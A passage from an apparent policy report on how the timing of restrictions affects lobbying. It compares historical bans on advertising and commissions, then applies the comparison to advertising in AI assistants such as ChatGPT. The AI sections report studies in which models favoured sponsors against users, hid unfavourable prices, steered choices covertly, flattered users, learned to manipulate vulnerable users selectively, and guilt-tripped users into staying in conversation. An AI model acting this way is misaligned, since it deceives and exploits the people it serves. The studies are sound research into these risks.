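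A ban is therefore better than disclosure when a seller's payment can influence a single answer that the user has to take on trust. A ban will still leave some people without help unless somebody provides a cheap alternative, and it has to cover contracts signed before it took effect and payments made through intermediaries.

A ban on payments from other companies also does nothing about an adviser who works for the seller. A bank has a reason to recommend its own funds even without a commission, because it earns more if the client buys them. Dutch law requires such firms to charge separately for advice on their own products, so they cannot present that advice as free, but this does not remove the incentive.

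## Does acting early weaken the lobbying against a rule?

Firms have usually fought hardest to protect money they were already earning. When a government acted early, firms often put up little resistance, and in a few cases they had not yet started business. But early action could still fail. A 1922 American radio proposal failed although hardly anyone lobbied against it, and a 1978 plan to restrict advertising to children failed because companies outside broadcasting fought it.

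The table compares 20 attempts. "PFOF" means payment for order flow, and a dash means that no rule took effect. The table omits rules that only required disclosure, as well as a few bans whose opponents left little evidence of their lobbying, such as the Dutch ban on commissions.

| Case | Instrument | Dependence at decision | Main opponents | Form of lobbying | Took effect and lasted | Practice fell | Harm fell | Avoided circumvention |
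|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio advertising, 1922 | Ban on direct advertising | Early: near zero | None organised | Little; AT&T sold airtime anyway | No | – | – | – |
| British radio advertising, 1922–26 | Ban | Early: near zero | None organised | Little; newspapers favoured the ban | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| British television minutes, 1954 | Volume cap | Early: zero | None organised | Little | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
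| German sales calls, 1970 | Opt-in rule | Early: near zero | Few firms | Court case | Yes | Probably | Probably | Partly |
| US cigarette commercials, 1970 | Ban on one product | Early: about 7% | Broadcasters | Request for a phase-out; lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| US children's advertising, 1978 | Audience exclusion | Early: probably under 10% | Food, toy and tobacco firms; broadcasters | $16 million campaign; lawsuit; pressure on Congress | No | – | – | – |
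| Quebec children's advertising, 1980 | Audience exclusion | Early: probably under 10% | A toy maker | Lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| US children's television minutes, 1990 | Volume cap | Early: probably under 10% | Larger broadcasters, at first | Negotiation | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Partly |
| Swedish children's advertising, 1991 | Audience exclusion | Early: near zero | A foreign advertiser | Court case | Yes | Yes, on Swedish channels | Unclear | No |
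| British PFOF, 2012 | Payment ban | Early: probably under 10% | Options brokers | Consultation responses | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Mostly |
| Australian PFOF, 2022 | Payment ban | Early: near zero | Two respondents | Consultation responses | Yes | Little to cut | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU PFOF, 2024 | Payment ban | Early overall, late for neobrokers | Germany; neobrokers | Pressure for a delay | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
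| British advertising of less healthy food, 2022 | Limits by product and time | Unclear | Food companies; broadcasters | Pressure for delay and exemptions | Yes, weakened | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Partly |
| US share-trading rules, 2022 | Auctions; stricter duties for brokers | Mixed: about 10% to 75% | Brokers; wholesalers; an exchange | Letters to the regulator | No | – | – | – |
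| US non-profit radio channels, 1934 | Reserved channels | Late: near 100% | Broadcasters | Testimony; mass mailing | No | – | – | – |
| US broadcast advertising minutes, 1963 | Volume cap | Late: near 100% | Broadcasters | Coordinated testimony; bill against the regulator | No | – | – | – |
| US do-not-call registry, 2003 | Opt-out rule | Late for call centres, early for most clients | Telemarketers | Lawsuits; pressure for exemptions | Yes | Yes, for lawful callers | At first | Partly |
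| British adviser commissions, 2012 | Payment ban | Late: over 50% | Advisers | Consultation responses | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Australian adviser commissions, 2013 | Payment ban | Late: high, no exact figure | Banks; advisers | Pressure for exemptions | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| EU adviser commissions, 2023 | Payment ban | Late for many intermediaries, lower for banks | Banks; insurers; Germany and Austria | Pressure on the Commission and governments | No | – | – | – |

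Ten of the 12 early proposals took effect, compared with three of the six late ones. This is weak evidence that timing matters, because if the five failures had been spread at random across the 18 proposals, two or fewer would have been early about 18% of the time.

### The same restriction at different levels of dependence

Payment for order flow is a useful comparison because regulators in several places considered restricting it, and their brokers depended on it to very different degrees. In Australia it was uncommon. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) already barred brokers from paying cash for another firm's orders if the payment exceeded what that firm paid them. In 2021 it proposed barring brokers from accepting such payments too. ASIC's *Response to submissions on CP 347* (2022) reports that six organisations replied and four broadly supported the plan. Two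 objected to having to ensure that intermediaries followed the rule. ASIC adopted the change as proposed, but did not change its approach to non-cash benefits after respondents disagreed about whether to tighten it.

Opposition was stronger where brokers earned more from the practice. In Britain, options brokers defended the payments, but the regulator went ahead. Germany, where the neobrokers were based, won a delay of about two years. American regulators never formally proposed a ban, and they withdrew two milder proposals that the industry disliked. This pattern fits the theory, although the American proposals were for different rules, and a new president had taken office by the time they were withdrawn.

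European Union governments responded at the same time to the same proposals to ban payment for order flow and adviser commissions. The Netherlands, which had already banned both, supported the EU-wide bans. Germany, where many firms depended on the payments, opposed them. Dependence probably influenced these positions, but Dutch politicians may have disliked such payments more from the beginning, which would explain both the national bans and the support for European ones.

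A late ban can succeed. Britain and Australia ended new commissions for financial advisers when many advisers relied on them, while the EU failed to do so. The British regulator could write the rule itself and gave advisers years to prepare. The EU plan needed approval from both Parliament and the member states, which gave opponents more chances to stop it.

Britain and the United States both considered banning radio advertising when their radio industries depended on it to almost the same degree. Prosser (2018), in *Marconi Proposes*, found that a British Post Office official, L. J. Brown, was in America in early 1922 and copied down Hoover's speech about "advertising chatter". Back in London, Brown highlighted the American conference's proposal to ban direct advertising but did not mention that the conference would also let AT&T experiment with selling airtime. By about the end of April,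 a British government committee had decided to prohibit advertising. Neither government faced much lobbying against a ban, so lobbying cannot explain why only Britain ended up with one.

In the United States, opposition grew as the industry came to depend on advertising. The 1922 conference, which Hoover had called to get the industry's advice, recommended the ban. McChesney reports that by the early 1930s an executive of the broadcasters' association was calling the conflict with reformers "a fight between life and death". By then, however, the industry had also acquired national networks and a much stronger trade association, which may also explain some of the opposition.

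### What else explains the results?

Hoover's lack of legal authority explains the failure to restrict American radio advertising in 1922 better than lobbying does. The British Post Office had that authority over radio in Britain, and financial regulators in Britain and Australia could also act under existing powers. But a legislature can take such powers away, as Congress did in 1980 when it limited the FTC's authority over children's advertising.

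Public annoyance helped the do-not-call registry pass almost unanimously, but it has not always been enough to produce a rule. In 1932 *Business Week* warned that radio was "threatened by a revolt of listeners", and a member of the Federal Radio Commission told broadcasters that "an irate public is besieging Congress". Congress still set no limit on advertising. Unlike sales calls, radio commercials paid for programmes. Public support can also need organising. In Canada, the Canadian Radio League, a campaign group, lobbied successfully for a public broadcaster, the CBC, according to the Graham Spry Fund's *The Mythology of Commercial Broadcasting and the Contemporary Crisis of Public Broadcasting* (1997).

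An industry accepts a restriction more easily when it has another source of income. British radio had the licence fee, and many brokers had interest and subscriptions. But a restriction can succeed even when the industry has no other income. American call centres that only rang households had none, and they still lost their fight against the restriction.

Divisions within industries helped both early and late rules. Stock exchanges wanted Europe to ban payment for order flow (PFOF), and tobacco companies offered to give up television advertising while broadcasters were trying to keep it. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar dispute between American banks and credit unions, which are non-profit rivals owned by their members. The banks were much richer but often failed to stop credit unions from expanding. Credit unions had a friendlier public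 image and a federal agency that wanted them to survive.

In children's advertising, the breadth of the proposal mattered most. Broadcasters fought the 1978 plan, which threatened whole categories of advertising, but largely accepted the 1990 law, which only trimmed the minutes of advertising allowed. Their dependence on revenue from children's advertising was probably low both times, so it cannot explain the difference. A narrow rule can therefore avoid opponents that an early but broad one would attract.

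### What firms did after the decision

Lobbying often continues after a law passes. For *Three Essays on Lobbying* (2014), Hye Young You analysed more than 630,000 American lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012. Almost half of the lobbying on specific bills came after Congress had approved them, when agencies were still working out the details.

Firms that lost the main decision responded in several ways:

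- They sued. Irwin Toy, the telemarketers and some radio companies all lost their main cases, but businesses later won narrower rulings that weakened American telemarketing rules.
- They sought exemptions. Telemarketers could still call recent customers, and Australian advisers kept old commissions for years.
- They asked for more time. Germany got its delay on PFOF, and the British government postponed its food advertising rules three times.
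- They pressed for repeal or a looser rule. European broadcasters gained more freedom over when to show advertisements almost 30 years after the EU set its limit.

Some industries also sought further limits on regulators after winning. Opponents of the children's advertising plan persuaded Congress to limit the FTC's power over unfair advertising in general. In 1964 the House voted to stop the FCC from limiting broadcast advertising, although the FCC had already dropped its plan.

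Opposition from existing firms often faded once they had adapted. The committee that reviewed the BBC in 1935 recommended no significant changes, according to Terramedia's *Official British media reports*, and the government kept the licence fee at ten shillings. Dutch advisers had already adjusted to working without commissions when the EU considered a ban.

New pressure can come from people who have never earned the forbidden income but would like to. The BBC did not need advertising in the early 1950s, but advertising agencies and some Conservatives campaigned for commercial television (Wilson, *Pressure Group*, 1961). British brokers are now in a similar position with payment for order flow (PFOF).

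### What research on lobbying has found

Studies of famous political fights can give a misleading picture of how often lobbyists win. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of organisations from lobbying records, weighted towards the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last issue he or she had worked on. The answers produced a list of 98 federal issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

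At the end, policy had not changed on 58 of the issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. The side with more resources won about half the time, with the figure ranging from 45% to 56% depending on whether the researchers counted campaign contributions, lobbying expenditure, members or something else.

Money had little visible effect, partly because both sides usually had rich supporters. One side had a large overall advantage on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy had that advantage on seven and won six, while people seeking change had it on 12 and won five. The White House made a bigger difference than money. In the study's statistical model, the chance that existing policy would survive two years fell from 88% to 29% if the administration wanted to change it.

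These results support acting early for a reason unrelated to the industry's dependence on the revenue. Before a government adopts a restriction, the industry is defending the status quo. Afterwards, the industry has to persuade politicians to change it, which is harder. But the industry has the advantage of defending the status quo even when the practice is new, because no rule exists yet.

Legislators may also fail to act even when opposition is weak. Nearly 100 groups supported abolishing a 3% American telephone tax, and nobody organised against them. The House passed the bill in 2000 with only two votes against, but the Senate ran out of time. Baumgartner and Leech found that the top 5% of issues attracted more than 45% of lobbying, and the bottom half less than 3%. A new practice may be too obscure to attract many lobbyists, but politicians may ignore it for the same reason.

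The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a small group of established organisations influences policy, even though total spending on each side tends to cancel out. If so, the danger of waiting may be that an industry becomes established in politics as well as richer. However, *When and why does business lose* examined European Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that companies often defended existing policy but lost ground to citizen groups, especially on issues with more conflict.

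### Why the evidence is limited

The 20 cases are too few to separate the effect of timing from those of legal authority, breadth and the other explanations. They are also not independent, because governments learn from one another, as Britain did from Hoover's speech. A firm that got what it wanted did not necessarily cause the result. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compares three measures of influence in Swiss energy policy: whether groups got what they wanted, how influential they thought they were, and how influential others thought they were. Only the first measure is available for most historical cases.

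Early proposals that failed are easy to miss. In March 1933, as Congress prepared to legalise beer, Senator Dill proposed banning radio advertisements for it in states that still prohibited alcohol. Stations had almost no beer advertising income to lose, but the Senate rejected the amendment by two votes, according to the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1933). Many other ideas never reached a vote, and some officials must have dropped theirs because they expected them to fail.

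Governments may also restrict some industries early because those industries are weak. Sweden had no established commercial broadcasters to oppose its 1991 ban on television advertising to children, and few Australian brokers had reason to defend payment for order flow. A powerful industry might have stopped the same rules even if it had depended just as little on the restricted revenue.

Successful lobbying can make an industry dependent on a revenue source. McChesney's *Freedom of the Press for Whom?* (2007) argues that the American decision in the 1930s to leave radio mostly to commercial stations became the model for television, cable and satellite. By 1963 television stations depended almost entirely on advertising, partly because radio broadcasters had lobbied successfully thirty years earlier. The television stations' strong opposition that year may therefore reflect the political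 strength that had let the industry become dependent on advertising, as well as the money they stood to lose.

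## How do AI assistants earn money, and how does that affect their answers?

AI assistants are at a much earlier stage of relying on advertising than American television was in 1963. ChatGPT carried no advertising until February 2026, and by the end of November advertisements brought in about 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot influence ChatGPT's answers, and nobody has shown that they do. In experiments, though, many models favoured a sponsor when their instructions gave them a reason to, and most users did not notice.

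### Where the money comes from

| Source of income | Who pays | How it might affect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Users, by the month | The company gains by making people feel they can't do without the service |
| Business use | Companies, per employee or by the amount of text processed | Charging by volume rewards longer answers |
| Advertising | Advertisers, per view or click | The company gains from more conversations, especially about things to buy |
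| Sales commissions | Merchants, as a share of each purchase | The company gains by recommending merchants that pay |
| Using conversations to target advertisements elsewhere | Advertisers on the company's other services | The company gains when people reveal more about themselves |

Subscriptions and business use still provide nearly all of OpenAI's income. Both also create incentives, but neither involves an outside seller paying to reach the user.

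Commissions are closer to the payments that financial advisers used to take. In January 2026 PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* reported that shops using Shopify's software would pay OpenAI 4% of their sales through ChatGPT's own checkout. When OpenAI launched the checkout, it said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reported that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout. A merchant could therefore improve its ranking by enabling the checkout and paying the fee. In March 2026 OpenAI moved away from this arrangement and let merchants use their own checkouts.

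### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

Suppose that someone on the free plan asks ChatGPT which coffee machine to buy. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, and *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, its guide for advertisers, explain what happens:

1. A coffee-machine maker has already written an advertisement and described the conversations in which it might be relevant. It has also set a maximum bid, say $4 a click.
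2. OpenAI's system checks whether it may show this person an advertisement. It excludes paid plans other than the cheapest, called Go, and accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. It also keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.
3. The system compares the available advertisements with the conversation. If the user has personalisation switched on, it may also draw on past chats and on what ChatGPT has stored about the user.
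4. It ranks the advertisements by several factors, including relevance and the advertisers' bids.
5. The winning advertisement appears in a labelled box below the answer, and the advertiser pays if the user clicks on it.

OpenAI has not published the formula for the fourth step. Search companies commonly multiply the bid by the chance of a click. By that method, an advertiser who bids $3 per click and gets clicks from 1% of viewers beats one who bids $5 and gets clicks from 0.4%, because the first is worth $30 per thousand views and the second $20.

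At first, advertisers on ChatGPT could pay only for views. The price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*). In May, OpenAI introduced payment by the click, along with tools that show advertisers how many people went on to buy something (OpenAI, 2026, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*). By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for results such as purchases.

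This change affects what OpenAI gains from a conversation. When advertisers pay by the view, OpenAI earns money from each extra answer with an advertisement underneath. If they pay by the click, a short conversation with someone about to buy a coffee machine earns it more than an hour of idle chat.

Users can switch personalisation off, but they still see advertisements that match the current conversation. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes an opt-in version that uses only the current topic, rough location and device type until the user agrees to more. Either way, advertisers see total views and clicks but not the conversations.

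### What OpenAI promises about answers

*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published in January 2026, sets out five principles. OpenAI says that advertising should help make AI more widely available and that it does not influence answers. It also says that conversations stay private from advertisers, that users can control personalisation and always have a way to avoid advertisements, and that it does not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend with it.

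The company backs up its promise about answers by running advertising on separate systems from the chat model. By default, the model has no access to the advertisement under its own answer, although a user can share it and ask about it. This makes it hard for a particular advertiser to change a particular answer.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has adjusted answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training process. The separation also does not prevent slower, more general effects, because OpenAI knows which subjects attract advertisers and decides how to train the next model.

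OpenAI can also change its policies, and has already changed some details. When the test began in February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would appear first. By October, the ranking also depended on bids. The test initially covered only logged-in adults, but logged-out users may now see ads too. In August, the company said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. None of these changes breaks the five principles, but ads that are more "native" to a conversation will probably be harder to tell apart from the answers.

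### What other companies do

Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 to keep advertising out of its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements kept separate from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time". The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses. Anthropic also promoted the promise in its Super Bowl commercials, so the policy doubles as marketing.

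Google sells advertisements in the AI-written answers on its search pages. But in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had no plans to put advertisements in Gemini, its separate assistant.

Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023. They appear below the answer, and in 2024 Microsoft added a short passage in which Copilot explains how the advertisement relates to the conversation. Copilot therefore helps introduce the advertised product, which ChatGPT does not do.

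Meta makes money from its assistant indirectly. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics. It initially left the European Union, Britain and South Korea out of the practice. A ban on advertisements inside assistants would not affect this use of conversations.

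In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that xAI would let them pay to appear in suggestions from its assistant, Grok. He thought the ideal time to advertise a product was when a user was trying to solve the problem it dealt with, which is also when a biased answer could do the most harm.

### From a test to a $3 billion rate

OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users on 9 February 2026. It expanded the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, then to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to another 31 countries. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion from tens of thousands of advertisers.

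In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said advertising revenue had risen from an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

The second number probably exaggerates the growth, because shops advertise far more around Cyber Monday than in an ordinary week. A small increase in revenue can also raise a run rate by a large amount. A rate of $2 billion a year is about $5.5 million a day, and $3 billion is about $8.2 million. If the higher rate lasted only a week, OpenAI would have earned about $19 million more than usual, although its run rate would have risen by $1 billion.

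### How much does OpenAI depend on advertising?

OpenAI's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports from the Wall Street Journal. Dependence on advertising before the holiday season was therefore

$2 billion ÷ $50 billion = 4%

and 6% at the Cyber Monday peak. In late August it was probably 2% to 3%. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts growth between the second and third quarters at 50%, which implies that the total was somewhere between $33 billion and $50 billion when advertising reached $1 billion.

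These percentages are rough. OpenAI is a private company and declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore says the run rate combines current subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products. The advertising figure may cover a different period and follow a different method.

OpenAI's advertising will bring in a little under $1 billion in 2026 if its annualized revenue grew steadily from zero in February to $1 billion in August and $2 billion in late November, and then stays between $2 billion and $3 billion through December. That would be about 2.5% of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected for the year. By any of these measures, a restriction adopted now would be early.

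The industry's reliance on advertising depends on which companies a rule covers. Anthropic does not rely on it at all. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising and Google gets most of its revenue that way, but ads inside their assistants bring in a much smaller share. Both companies might still fight a rule limited to assistants if they expected it to spread to social media and search, much as cigarette companies fought the American plan to restrict advertising to children.

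An average also obscures how much more some parts of OpenAI depend on advertising than others. Business customers would hardly notice a ban, but advertising is the free service's only direct income, although some of its users go on to buy subscriptions.

### Revenue that investors already expect

Share prices already reflect expected income, so a ban on advertising could cost OpenAI's investors money even while advertising brings in little. In that sense, the company could depend on advertising before earning much from it.

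OpenAI has encouraged such expectations. Stan reported in June that the company aims for $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, which is twice its total run rate in November 2026. Advertising revenue would have to grow from $2 billion, multiplying by about 2.7 every year for four years. If OpenAI's other revenue quadrupled to about $200 billion by then, advertising would make up a third of the total, and a restriction would count as intermediate instead of early.

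OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced that ChatGPT ads had passed a $1 billion run rate. It was under pressure to justify an $852 billion valuation and presented advertising as part of a "diversified business model" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). By December it was trying to raise $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*).

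Nobody outside the company knows how much of that valuation depends on advertising. If investors expected advertising to produce a profit of $10 billion a year and wanted a 10% return, they would value it at $100 billion, or 8% of the company, even though advertising revenue in 2026 will be under $1 billion. Disappointing results elsewhere can make advertising more important to the company. OpenAI's total run rate barely changed in October and November, and when asked about this, the company pointed to how fast advertising was growing.

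Expected revenue creates weaker dependence than actual revenue. If a government banned advertising in ChatGPT tomorrow, shareholders would lose money on paper, but OpenAI would not have to replace much of its current income. Investors also know that forecasts often fail. But they have a reason to lobby now, several years before advertising reaches 10% of OpenAI's revenue.

### Does advertising pay for free access?

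OpenAI defends advertising mainly as a way to serve people who cannot or will not pay. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, most of them for free. The Go plan costs $8 a month in the United States, and many people in poorer countries cannot afford it even at a reduced price.

Someone on the free plan can turn off advertisements but gets fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most consumers on its survey panel would put up with advertisements in return for free access, although they disliked anything that made it hard to tell help from promotion.

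But advertising covers little of OpenAI's costs. At a rate of $2 billion a year, it brings in about $2 per weekly user. The average is higher among users who see advertisements, because OpenAI does not show them to everyone. Forlini cites a forecast that the company will spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026. Investors are therefore paying for much of what users receive, with or without advertising.

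The argument is stronger when applied to the cost of one more answer. At $25 per thousand views, an advertisement earns 2.5 cents per view, and a short text answer may well cost less than that to produce. If so, advertising gives OpenAI a reason to let free users send more messages, even though the revenue does not come close to covering the cost of developing the models.

### When the sponsor's message is part of the answer

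Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish between static advertisements, which are separate from the answer, and generative ones, in which the model works a sponsor's material into the answer. ChatGPT's advertisements are static. With generative advertising, someone who asks for the best running shoes under $100 might get an answer that discusses a new brand alongside established ones because the new brand's maker paid for the mention. A programming assistant might suggest a sponsor's commercial software when a free program would do.

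Generative advertisements would be harder to police because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so an inspector who hears of a suspicious answer may be unable to reproduce it. Developers use people's reactions to answers to improve later models. Wu and Bao also warn that if developers do not mark the sponsored parts of those answers, a later model might continue to favour a product after its maker has stopped paying.

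One proposal is that a sponsored answer should keep at least a set fraction of the usefulness it would have had without the sponsor, and that the system should record the source of every part of the answer. If the fraction were 90%, an answer could be 10% less useful and still pass. The proposal is sensible, but somebody would have to measure usefulness, and the company selling the advertisements would have an interest in the result.

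In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested how models behave when a company's interests conflict with the user's. They gave models a commercial reason to favour sponsored products, and most of the models put the company ahead of the user in at least some situations. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. In 94%, GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option. In 24%, Qwen 3 Next hid prices that made the sponsor look bad.

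The researchers created these conflicts themselves, so the percentages do not describe what Grok or ChatGPT does for ordinary users. But the results suggest that a company could bias a model's recommendations with a few lines of instruction, without retraining it.

Users are poor at noticing such bias. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with an AI model. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The search page gave sponsored books better positions, but only 22% of the people using it chose one, about what one would expect if the positions had made no difference. When a model tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61% did.

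Most participants did not realise the model was steering them. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the model to hide its purpose, fewer than 10% detected it. People probably cared little which of several appealing books they got, so the effect may be smaller for a car or a mortgage. Even so, this is a serious problem for disclosure rules, because the label failed where users get one piece of advice at a time.

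An earlier experiment suggests why a company might prefer not to label advertisements. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues assigned each of 179 people to a chatbot without advertisements, one that put unlabelled advertisements in its answers, or one that labelled them. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled advertisements higher. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

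Hidden persuasion does not always work well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

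The different results are compatible because the political chatbot had a harder task. It could raise its subject only when the topic came up, and it then had to change an opinion that people already held. An advertiser needs only to influence a choice between similar products when the user asks for help. Velez and colleagues' findings are a reason to doubt that advertising in assistants will quietly transform what people believe, but they are less reassuring about what people buy.

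### Keeping people talking

A company can also change an assistant's answers to make people return more often, without favouring any product. The best-known case occurred in ChatGPT almost ten months before it carried advertisements, though critics of advertising tend to blame advertising for such changes.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon found that it flattered them, praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. A few expert testers had felt that something was wrong with the model, but users in a limited trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

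Training a model to win approval can also change how it treats only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. The experiment didn't use real people, and a company would normally train on more than ratings, but it shows how a model could pass an inspection based on typical users and still harm a small minority.

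*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion chatbot apps. In roughly 40% of cases, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The audit could not establish whether the developers intended this or the models picked it up from their training data.

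The researchers then tried the same tactics in controlled conversations with 3,300 American adults. The most effective produced up to 14 times as much further conversation as an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that pursues longer conversations may lose customers.

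Many companion apps earn their money from subscriptions and paid extras. Their makers, like those of advertising-funded services, have a financial incentive to keep users attached, and a ban on advertising would not remove that incentive.

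## Which laws and bills already restrict how AI assistants earn money?

Most laws and bills written for AI assistants protect minors, and more of them limit features that keep people talking than limit advertising. Utah also restricts advertising shown to adults, but only in mental health chatbots. General consumer law already forbids disguised advertising in the United States and the European Union. In most American states, though, a company may show adults labelled advertisements matched to the conversation.

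| Law or bill | Instrument | What it restricts | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's 2025 law | Disclosure rule; limit on targeting | Advertising in mental health chatbots | All users | In force since May 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure rule | No revenue; requires notices that the chatbot is not human | All users, with extra notices for minors | In force since January 2026 |
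| Washington HB 2225 | Audience exclusion | Many techniques that prolong use | Minors | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Audience exclusion | Rewards that prolong use; simulated emotional dependence | Minors | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (US) | Audience exclusion | Advertising, profiling and features that encourage use | Minors | Passed a Senate committee in August 2026 |
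| AI Advertising Disclosure Act (US) | Disclosure rule | Undisclosed payments that influence answers | All users | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Addictive Design Act (US) | Audience exclusion | Listed features, including paying to continue a conversation | Minors | Introduced in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Outright ban | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | All users | Ban in force since February 2025 |
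| EU KIDS Act | Audience exclusion | Features likely to create emotional dependency | Minors | Proposed in September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Opt-out rule; limits on targeting | Addictive features; some personalised advertising | All users | Proposed in November 2026 |

### Utah's limits on advertising

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that hold the kind of conversation a person might have with a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe that they can. The law probably doesn't cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, although many people talk to it about their problems.

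A supplier may advertise a specific product in a conversation only if the chatbot "clearly and conspicuously identifies the advertisement as an advertisement" and discloses any sponsorship or agreement behind it. The supplier may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, with one exception: it may use the conversation to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself.

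If someone tells such a chatbot they cannot sleep, the supplier is not allowed to respond with an advertisement for sleeping pills, but it may show the same advertisement, labelled, to every user. The rule would be expensive for suppliers if a legislature applied it to general assistants, because advertisers pay to reach ChatGPT users at the moment they ask about a product.

The law also forbids suppliers from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties. Its advertising limits may have a loophole, because they allow a chatbot to recommend a licensed professional, even by name, whether or not that professional paid for the recommendation.

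Utah can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can make it give up money it earned by breaking the law. At ChatGPT's ad price of $25 per thousand views, one maximum fine would equal the income from 100,000 ad views.

### Two bills in Congress on advertising

The Youth AI Privacy Act would go further than Utah's law, but only for minors. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), the bill would ban chatbots from showing minors advertisements, using their personal data to profile them, or including features such as push alerts that encourage them to spend more time. The FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could enforce it.

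The bill would also bar companies from using what a minor types for anything except producing an answer or dealing with safety problems. A company could then not use a teenager's conversations to choose advertisements on its other services, as Meta does with conversations with its assistant. A ban on advertisements only within the chatbot would not prevent this.

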